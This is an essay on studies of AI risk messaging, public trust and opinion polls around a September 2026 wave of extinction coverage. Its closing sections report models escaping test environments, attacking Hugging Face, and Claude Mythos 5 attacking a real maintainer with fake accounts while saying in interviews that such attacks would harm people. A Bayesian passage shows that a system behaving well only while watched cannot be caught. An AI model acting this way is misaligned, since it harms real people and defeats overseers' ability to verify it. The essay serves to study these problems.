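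A text about losses to society lowered acceptance by 0.83 points, or 10 percent of the scale's range. One about technical and ethical problems lowered it by 0.56 points (7 percent), and one about personal losses lowered it by 1.96 points (24 percent). All three texts mentioned jobs, but the one on personal losses contained the most bad news, including a collapse in translators' revenue, leaked trade secrets and falling pay for low-skilled workers. Its greater effect may come from the amount of bad news as much as from the kind, so it isn't clear evidence that people care most about their own money and privacy.

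The experiment has two further weaknesses. The control group had nothing to read, so Ma and colleagues could not separate the effect of these particular risks from the effect of reading any text at all. They also kept only people who finished the questionnaire in 30 to 300 seconds. The risk groups had an extra paragraph to read, so these limits may have excluded different people from those groups than from the control group.

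The study's evidence on benefits is correlational. All participants rated the usefulness and ease of use of AI tools before seeing the texts, and those who gave higher ratings were also more willing to use the tools. Finding AI useful may make people more willing to use it, or people who already like AI may rate it as more useful. Acceptance of this kind is also closer to reliance than to trust.

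### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, they tried 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The researchers say openly that they consider extinction a real danger and want public pressure for regulation that would reduce it. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the opinion research behind their argument.

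In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This method is good at ranking messages because respondents can't call all of them compelling, but it doesn't measure how compelling any of them is. Even if respondents had found all 18 unconvincing, one theme would still have come first. Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anybody signed a petition or changed their mind about AI. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly received one could lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, which included a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt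 "what's even real anymore".

Their advocacy doesn't obviously bias the ranking, since people who fear extinction have little reason to want it to come last. But they had a strategy to defend, and they spend most of the paper arguing from psychology that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with what affects them personally. The message test fits that argument but doesn't test any of the three explanations. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' study also ranked extinction low. The message test result also counts somewhat against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about the public, because it would be hard to distract people with the theme they find least compelling.

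Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that heard extinction arguments at far greater length than a headline allows. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. Just before and just after the event, the survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

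About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps. Fifty-four of the 89 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it, and six lowered it. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

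These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their estimates were already very high. The median AI researcher answered 5 percent when a 2023 survey asked a similar question without assuming that companies would be unimpeded. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments, from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. The audience survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of interested newcomers for at least that evening, but it doesn't show how the same hour would affect people who wouldn't have come.

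### Experiments that measured trust

None of these studies measured whether a message changed trust in AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI and beliefs about its power, but not trust. Brauner and colleagues asked about trust in robots as a general trait, but only before participants read an article. Participants who were more trusting saw fewer risks and more benefits, whichever article they read.

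Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) measured trust as an outcome in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. They used six questions on a seven-point scale to measure people's willingness to rely on a system and to feel safe doing so. This is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, but it leaves out the condition about being unable to monitor the other party. In the first experiment, 862 Germans read a news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. One version of the article stressed progress, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability problems. The chatbot was also described as warm and empathetic to some readers, as precise and objective to others, and in neither way to the rest.

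Silva Luna and colleagues reported that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points, or 7 percent of the scale's range, compared with the risk version. This figure applies only to people who read neither description of the chatbot. In their statistical model, the frame's effect can differ by description, and combining the model's estimates gives a much smaller difference for people who read a description.

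| Description of the chatbot | Trust after the progress version minus trust after the risk version |
|---|---|
| None | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.03 |
| Precise and objective | −0.05 |

A brief description of the chatbot apparently cancelled the effect of the frame. Among readers of the risk version, calling the chatbot precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points, slightly more than giving them the progress version instead would have. The evidence for the warm description is weaker, because its interaction with the frame was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No group read a neutral article, so it is impossible to tell whether the progress version raised trust or the risk version lowered it.

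Silva Luna and colleagues measured fear and hope in this experiment, and neither explained why trust was higher after the progress version. Their sample may have been too small to detect a weak link, but the result is a reason to measure fear of AI and distrust of AI separately.

In the second experiment, another 868 Germans read an article about AI and labour shortages, again framed as progress or risk, and then chatted about brain–computer interfaces with a chatbot, either "Kai", which had a human face and a warm manner, or the terse "InfoBot". The article's frame now made a difference of only 0.11 points to trust on a seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had read the risk version were more afraid, and more fearful people trusted the chatbot less, but this indirect effect amounted to only 0.05 points. The researchers had not assigned fear at random, so something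 else about fearful people might account for their lower trust.

Direct experience may have replaced whatever the article suggested, which would fit Hoff and Bashir's idea of learned trust. But the two experiments used different articles, and the article in the second was unrelated to the subject of the chat. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to give everyone the same article and let a randomly chosen half use the system it describes.

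Careless answering may have hidden some effects in both experiments, because people who tick the same box all the way down a page add noise to the data. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of the respondents, so they loosened the rule before analysing any data.

Earlier experiments that varied only the introduction to a system found no effect on trust. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 494 people used a program that advised them how urgent a medical problem was. Average trust was 4.5 on a seven-point scale whether the researchers had described the program as AI, made it seem human or introduced it neutrally. Reliance also varied little, with 76 to 79 percent of each group changing their judgement to follow the advice. *Framing Effects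 on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* likewise found that giving people different ground rules for thinking about a robot made no difference to how trustworthy they considered it. These experiments show that a label can be too weak to affect trust, but neither presented AI as a danger, and a frightening story might still have an effect.

Warnings about a specific failing of AI have had a measurable effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested warnings that discredited AI as a source before people read false information it had generated. Among 620 participants, those who got the warning trusted AI-generated information less than those who saw the misinformation without it. The warning accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in trust, and a warning combined with a later correction accounted for about 4 percent.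 Because the information was false, the lower trust was better calibrated in Lee and See's terms. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief caution before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot also made people harder to sway.

Trust in AI companies has to be tested separately from trust in AI itself. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho gave people descriptions of companies with different characteristics and found that people trusted a company more when it was open and communicated with the public. If a company's chief executive warns about extinction, people might therefore see the warning as candid and trust the company more, while also seeing its products as more dangerous. No experiment described here has tested whether both effects occur together.

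### How long the effects last

The table below compares these results. Hoes and Gilardi, Brauner and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares found changes in perceived risk or safety but did not measure trust afterwards, so their studies cannot show that frightening messages make people trust AI less.

| Study | Message | Outcome and size | When measured | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines or none | AI's perceived capability for catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 points on a 1–5 scale | Same survey | Not measured |
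| Brauner and colleagues | Positive or negative article on robots | Perceived safety 5.6 points in 100 higher after positive articles | Same survey | Not measured; trust asked only beforehand |
| Ma and colleagues | Text on risks or none | Acceptance down 0.56 to 1.96 points on a 1–9 scale | Same survey | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 campaign messages | Existential risk last of six themes | Same survey | Not measured |
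| Kestin and Soares | Talk and discussion, no control group | Average risk estimate up 6.4 percentage points | Same evening | Not measured |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, article only | Progress or risk article | Trust in AI, 1–7 scale | Same survey | 0.43 higher after progress, if the article gave no description of the chatbot |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, article and chat | Progress or risk article | Trust in the chatbot, 1–7 scale | Same survey, after the chat | No clear difference (0.11) |
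| *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids* | Program presented as AI, as humanlike or neutrally | Trust and following advice | After using the program | No difference |
| *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* | Different ground rules for judging a robot | Perceived trustworthiness | After the introduction | No difference |
| *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* | Warning about AI as a source | Trust in AI-generated information | Same survey | Lower; about 1% of variation |
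| Prissé and colleagues | Descriptions of AI companies | Trust in the companies | After the description | Higher for open, communicative companies |

There is very little evidence on how long framing effects last. Silva Luna and colleagues' participants took about 9 minutes to complete the first experiment and 14 to complete the second. Ma and colleagues' participants had at most five minutes between opening the questionnaire and finishing it. The Harvard audience answered again after about an hour. None of these studies reports questioning participants again a day or a week later, and neither do Hoes and Gilardi or Brauner and colleagues. Their results describe what people think soon after receiving the message.

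An effect of 7 percent of a scale could be gone by the next morning. It could also build up, because people see many stories about AI in a year and an experiment usually shows them one article or a handful of headlines. Brauner and colleagues suggested that effects could build up and called for research on repeated messages. To find out whether they fade or build up, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people different news about AI for several weeks, then ask about fear and trust both at the end and a month later.

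## The September 2026 wave of extinction coverage

For weeks in September 2026, Americans saw news about human extinction on social media, on the evening newscasts and in posts by their president. This was far more exposure than the few headlines in a framing experiment, and it offers a rough natural test. If heavy coverage of extinction makes people more afraid of AI, pollsters who asked the same question before and after the wave should have found more fear afterward.

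### From a resignation to the evening news

On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026) also quoted his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

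Fortune's headline said Coxon had spent three years at "the lab", but the article gave three years as his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bode, he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Readers who saw only the headline would have overestimated how long he had worked at the company he was criticising.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Public figures on both the left and the right also expressed alarm on the first day. Jon Favreau, who wrote speeches for Barack Obama, and Bill Ackman, a billionaire investor aligned with Donald Trump's movement, both reposted Coxon with the comment "Concerning". Ted Lieu, a Democratic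 congressman, used the thread to promote a bipartisan bill for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. By Monday, stocks had fallen, Microsoft had published a code of conduct that put AI under human control, and the United Nations human rights chief had called for urgent action, according to *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report published by RTL Today.

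That evening, AI was the top story on ABC, NBC and CBS. Bonilla complained that ABC and NBC echoed hysterical fears of an apocalypse, and praised CBS for letting viewers decide. If he was right, the three networks gave AI similar prominence, which matters for agenda setting, but framed it differently. But his comparison is one critic's impression of one evening, and he was looking for bias.

Earlier that Monday, Trump had answered the warnings in six posts, calling the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put this fear in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and assured the audience that the robots would not take over.

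Trump's posts form a complete frame of the kind Entman described. He defined the problem as a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, blamed it partly on Democrats for stoking the panic, and condemned AI's opponents as traitors. His remedy was a strong and clever president, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail. Some of his Silicon Valley allies had promoted a similar view the week before, when his AI adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season.

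### Criticism of the coverage

Critics on the left and right thought journalists had been too willing to repeat the warnings, but disagreed about who benefited. On the left, Lennard wrote on 14 September that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Truthdig published a similar argument on 22 September. Two days later, Bode accused the press of telling people that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. That overstates what Coxon, at least, had claimed. He was warning about systems that companies might build within a few years, and a forecast like that is much harder to refute than a false report about existing software.

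On the right, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (Graham, 2026) compared the newscasts to past panic over global warming, a comparison Trump had made four days earlier. Bonilla and Trump, both critics of the coverage on the right, disagreed about how regulation would affect AI companies. Bonilla suspected a campaign for rules that would favour the industry, while Trump asked why companies would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Neither view establishes whether the warnings were sincere, and people who think talk of doom is marketing also disagree about that.

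Linehan (2026) argued in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers short on answers. In On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman discussed two competing stories, one that maximises AI's power and one that minimises it, and how believers in either may misunderstand the technology. A viewer who watched an anxious newscast and then read the president's posts would have met both stories within a day, with little help in choosing between them.

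### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac University provides the cleanest comparison of opinion before and after the wave began. In March, 55 percent of the Americans it surveyed said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent said it would do more good than harm. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the figures were 53 and 34 percent.

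If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397, chance could produce a difference of about four points in either direction. The wave of coverage could therefore have raised the share of people expecting harm by two or three points without showing up clearly in the polls. A large rise is unlikely, unless opinion had improved over the summer and then fallen back. The forecasts that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) collected in spring and early summer show little sign of such an improvement.

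But Quinnipiac's question may be a poor test of the extinction coverage's effect because it is about daily life. An office worker could watch the newscasts, become much more worried about human survival, and still give the same answer in both months because she expects her chatbot to do more good than harm at work. A question about extinction would be the ideal test, but Quinnipiac's question about human survival has no matching result from March.

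Navigator, an American polling project, measured AI's net favourability (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) at minus 9 in September, the month of heaviest coverage, and plus 1 in early October. This would fit a scare followed by a recovery, but the two results don't include an August reading, so they can't show whether favourability had fallen beforehand. Net scores also vary a lot by chance, because each person who switches from unfavourable to favourable lowers one share and raises the other. With 1,000 respondents in each poll, sampling alone could produce a swing of about eight points.

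| Pollster and sample | Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, random phone numbers | Will AI do more harm or more good in daily life? | 55% more harm (19–23 March 2026) | 53% more harm (released 30 September 2026) |
| Navigator | Favourable or unfavourable view of AI | Net −9 (September 2026) | Net +1 (early October 2026) |
| Gallup (2026), random panel | Does AI do more harm than good? | 31% more harm (2025) | 39% more harm (4–11 May 2026) |
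| YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, opt-in panel | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives (2023) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September 2026) |

Americans' views of AI were already worsening before September 2026, so a pollster who compared that month with 2025 would mistakenly attribute the earlier change to the wave of coverage. In Gallup's polling, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose eight points in the year to May 2026, though this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40 percent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, also reported that views of AI were souring.

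Answers to YouGov's American polls on extinction had also changed a lot without any such wave. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* covered an early poll in which 46 percent were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported 36 percent in the survey of 27 November to 3 December 2024. AI was improving quickly during this period, so the ten-point drop suggests that these answers depend on more than what the technology can do.

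On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed warnings from the same week. The British question should not be combined with the American one, because it is about whether extinction is plausible, and a person can find extinction unrealistic but still feel somewhat concerned about it.

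YouGov's account of the United States is also less calm than Quinnipiac's. YouGov headlined its 18–21 September poll for The Economist *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both pollsters may be right, since concern about AI's risks could have risen in September while expectations about daily life stayed the same.

### High readings without an earlier one

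The questions in September's most striking polls were asked only once. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned), while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In a Politico poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published on 16 September. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the figure as 63 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism, but respondents were hopeful about scientific advances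 and wanted to slow development, not stop it. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also polled Americans about AI in this period.

High figures like these describe what people said in September, but they don't show that people had changed their minds. If 73 percent were concerned in September, the share in August could have been 50 percent or 75 percent. In the first case the wave might have frightened millions of people, and in the second concern did not rise overall. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overlooked this by using the word "now", which implies a change. "Terrified" is also too strong for people who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate.

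Polls from before the wave suggest that fear may already have been common. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, as the title indicates, some people must have accepted both statements. They may have pictured a fairly stupid system in charge of dangerous weapons, or they may have agreed with each statement without comparing it with the others.

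Wording can also make a minority look like a majority. In May and June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent, both from September, are more than twice as high, but they include people who considered the risk moderate or the outcome possible, not necessarily likely. Because the three polls asked different questions, the higher September figures don't show that fear rose.

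The Argument's poll also found that 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Agenda setting should change this measure of salience first, so repeating the question in late September would have tested the wave's effect more directly than asking again whether people were afraid.

### How fear became more partisan

YouGov's figures suggest that fear of AI has undergone what political scientists call sorting, in which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party or ideology. In 2023, liberals were three points less likely than conservatives to be concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, they were 17 points more likely. The share of liberals who were concerned rose by 19 points over that period, while the share of conservatives fell by one point.

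Much of the rise in concern among liberals probably came after 2024. Only 36 percent of all adults were concerned in late 2024. If liberals were about three in ten adults and 61 percent of them were already concerned then, only about 25 percent of everyone else could have been. That would have been unusually low, since 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 and 44 percent in 2026.

Before the wave, Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Its full statistical model explained only 8 percent of the variation between people. But two YouGov surveys found party gaps in the spring of 2026, months before Coxon resigned.

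| Survey | Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | – | 37% |
| YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 9–11 May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 69% | 68% |
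| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was nine points in March and May, and 24 points in September. It may have widened during the wave, but the three questions differ too much to establish that. The March question asked about any technology, which could include nuclear weapons. The September figures count only people who chose "very serious", so they leave out Republicans who considered the risks somewhat serious. Subtracting the nine-point party gap in March from the 17-point ideological gap in September wouldn't measure the change either, because comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out Democrats who call themselves moderate.

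The surveys do show that some sorting came before the wave, so Trump's posts of 14 September can't have started the sorting. They might have strengthened it, because people who have no time to study an issue often take their position from signals sent by politicians they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. If a cue from Trump explained the whole pattern, concern should have fallen among conservatives, but it was almost the same as three years earlier.

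A subtler version of the cue explanation, in which cues built up over years, is harder to dismiss. Trump's administration had opposed AI regulation long before September, and according to Basu he had favoured fast development from the start. These signals could have held conservatives' concern steady when it might otherwise have risen along with liberals', since both groups heard about the same increasingly powerful systems. The signals could also have made liberals more worried, if people who disliked Trump grew suspicious of a technology he championed.

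The source of a warning may affect who finds it convincing, even when no politician has commented on it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an early round of tests in which people read that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The same three executives were among the most prominent people calling for a slowdown in September, so their warnings could have moved liberals more than conservatives even if Trump had said nothing. Yet respondents in the Engagious tests supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on regulation.

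People may also have changed how they label themselves. YouGov's figures compare people who called themselves liberal in 2023 with those who did so in 2026, and the two groups were not identical. If some people who already feared AI had started to call themselves liberal, the liberal figure would have risen without anyone becoming more afraid. Pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly to find out. News coverage gives another reason not to treat the present division as natural or permanent. Allaham and colleagues found that, up to 2024, right-leaning American outlets were the ones that wrote about loss of control and human extinction when they covered failures of AI safety.

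### Other reasons opinion could have changed

Even a clear rise in fear during September would not prove that the coverage caused it. Some effect is plausible, since experiments have found small immediate effects from a few extinction headlines. But the whole country was exposed to the wave at once, so pollsters had no comparable group of Americans who had missed it. Several other things also happened in the same months.

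Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and entered real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's experimental models had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Both companies paused some of their tests. People who became more afraid after learning of this were responding to evidence about AI systems, regardless of how anxious the newsreader sounded. Nearly everyone learned of the incidents from the news, so a poll can't easily separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the framing.

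News about jobs could also have made people gloomier. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). CBS News (2026) found in May that majorities of both younger and older adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Worry about work explains a poor general opinion of AI better than it explains fear of extinction, but respondents may not separate that worry from that fear when a pollster asks how serious AI's risks are.

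The third rival cause is the election campaign. Data centres had become a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and candidates had reasons to attack or defend AI regardless of the news coverage. The campaign could explain a growing gap between parties better than the coverage, because the networks broadcast the same warnings to everyone.

Britain had no midterm elections, so the American campaign can hardly be the main reason for the growing worry that YouGov reported there. But British people heard about the same resignation and the same escaped models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events themselves.

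## Why loyalty is harder to check than competence

When people explain their worries about AI in their own words, they often have something other than extinction in mind. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common worry was unreliability, which includes wrong answers, invented references and the effort of checking for them. It came up in 26.7 percent of the interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3 percent) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9 percent). The news site digit.fyi adds that 14.7 percent mentioned governance and about 11 percent had no concerns. The participants already used Claude and were talking to a product of the company they might have wanted to criticise, so the interviews probably understate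 distrust of AI companies.

Smaller studies also found many complaints about mistakes. *Generative Confidants* (2026) studied people who turned to chatbots for emotional support. Their most common concern, raised by 13 participants, was misleading advice or responses that showed no understanding of their situation. *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026) collected open answers about generative AI. Poor or unreliable output came up nine times, as did the need for a person to check it, while data, confidentiality and bias came up only four times. One respondent used AI as "a second pair of eyes" and trusted it only when already happy with the results.

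### Four reasons for distrust

People who distrust AI mostly give one of four reasons: it makes mistakes, it serves its maker, bad people will use it, or it may act on its own. An office worker could run into all four in one week. Her chatbot invents a clause in a contract. It recommends its maker's paid service when a free one would do. A fraudster uses the same chatbot to write a message that sounds like her boss. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) pays for her train ticket from an account she never told it to use.

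These problems need different remedies. A more accurate chatbot would get the contract right, but it might also improve the fraudster's message. Even a chatbot that was completely loyal to its users wouldn't protect people from the fraudster, because he is a user too. Fear of misuse is therefore mainly distrust of other people.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose the agents. Twelve percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would do harm. The question forced a choice, so the answers don't measure how worried people were about either.

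People rank their fears differently when they answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them for their main reason. Of that group, 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. The control category includes worries about people as well as about machines acting on their own. One man in it wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI. Another 18 percent mentioned damage to accurate information, which could come from AI's mistakes or from people spreading lies with it. The most common reason, at 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. This fear is hardly distrust, since a chatbot that did everything right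 could still make its users lazy.

Distrust of AI companies is easier to identify because pollsters ask about it directly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. In Anthropic's own survey, 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Someone who distrusts these companies may accept that a chatbot is competent and still suspect its recommendations.

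A single bad answer can support more than one of these complaints. If a chatbot invents a court case, one reader may conclude that it is bad at law and another that it lied. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, used separate labels for unreliability, incompetence, dishonesty and malevolence, as well as one for deception, whose definition included made-up answers.

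### What a clean record can prove

The office worker can learn a good deal about her chatbot's mistakes through repeated use. If she checks 1,000 of its references and finds that 30 are invented, the true rate for similar requests is probably between 2 and 4 percent.

A user can't measure a chatbot's loyalty the way she can measure its competence. Here, a loyal system is one that keeps acting in her interest even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. A disloyal system may behave well for as long as that benefits it, like a bookkeeper who keeps perfect accounts until he handles a large enough sum. Until then, his accounts are the same as an honest bookkeeper's, just as a disloyal chatbot drafts the same letters as a loyal one.

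In an invented example, a user starts out 90 percent sure that her chatbot is loyal, which gives odds of 9 to 1. She then has 1,000 interactions without a slip, meaning an act that reveals disloyalty. Assume that a loyal system never slips. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, she divides her odds by the chance that a disloyal system would have produced the same clean record. If a disloyal system slips with probability *s* in each interaction, her new odds are 9 ÷ (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

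| How often a disloyal system slips | Its chance of 1,000 clean interactions | Odds of loyalty afterwards | Probability of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 interactions | 0.004% | About 208,000 | 99.9995% |
| Once in 1,000 interactions | 37% | About 24 | 96% |
| Never while observed | 100% | 9 | 90% |

A system that slipped once in 100 interactions would almost certainly have been caught by now. One that slipped once in 1,000 would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of going undetected. If the system never slips while observed, the person checking it has learned nothing about its loyalty, and a million more clean interactions wouldn't change that.

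In practice she doesn't know which kind of disloyal system she might have. If she splits her 10 percent doubt equally among the three kinds in the table, her odds that the system is loyal are about 20 to 1 after 1,000 clean interactions. More clean interactions can't raise the odds above 27 to 1, because they can't rule out the kind that never slips.

The calculation also makes her task look easier than it is, because it assumes that she notices every slip. If she notices only one in ten, she will see about one slip per 1,000 interactions from a system that slips once in 100. Honest mistakes can also look like slips. When the chatbot recommends its maker's product, it may be favouring the company or may not know about the free one.

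Mayer and colleagues expected people to learn about each other's benevolence through their dealings. That is reasonable if the other party sometimes has to give something up to show goodwill. A colleague who gives up a free weekend to help provides better evidence of goodwill than one who has been pleasant at many meetings. An AI system that drafts a letter well is more like the pleasant colleague, because a disloyal system would have as much reason to do it well as a loyal one.

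### What one model said and what it did

Specialists can create harder situations than letter-writing, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, did so by accident. It had given several AI models a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such action in nine of the 43 runs by its own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm resulted.

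Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, which is far more often than any disloyal system in the worked example. At that rate, even ten clean runs in a row would be unlikely. But each run was a long, difficult task under permissive conditions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would misbehave while helping someone with a spreadsheet, and thousands of ordinary conversations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

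During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined whether this error explained the attack. They recreated the moment just before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

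With about four of these changes, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task, which would have reassured anyone who had only interviewed it about the situation. But even with all 16 changes, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would do harm. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

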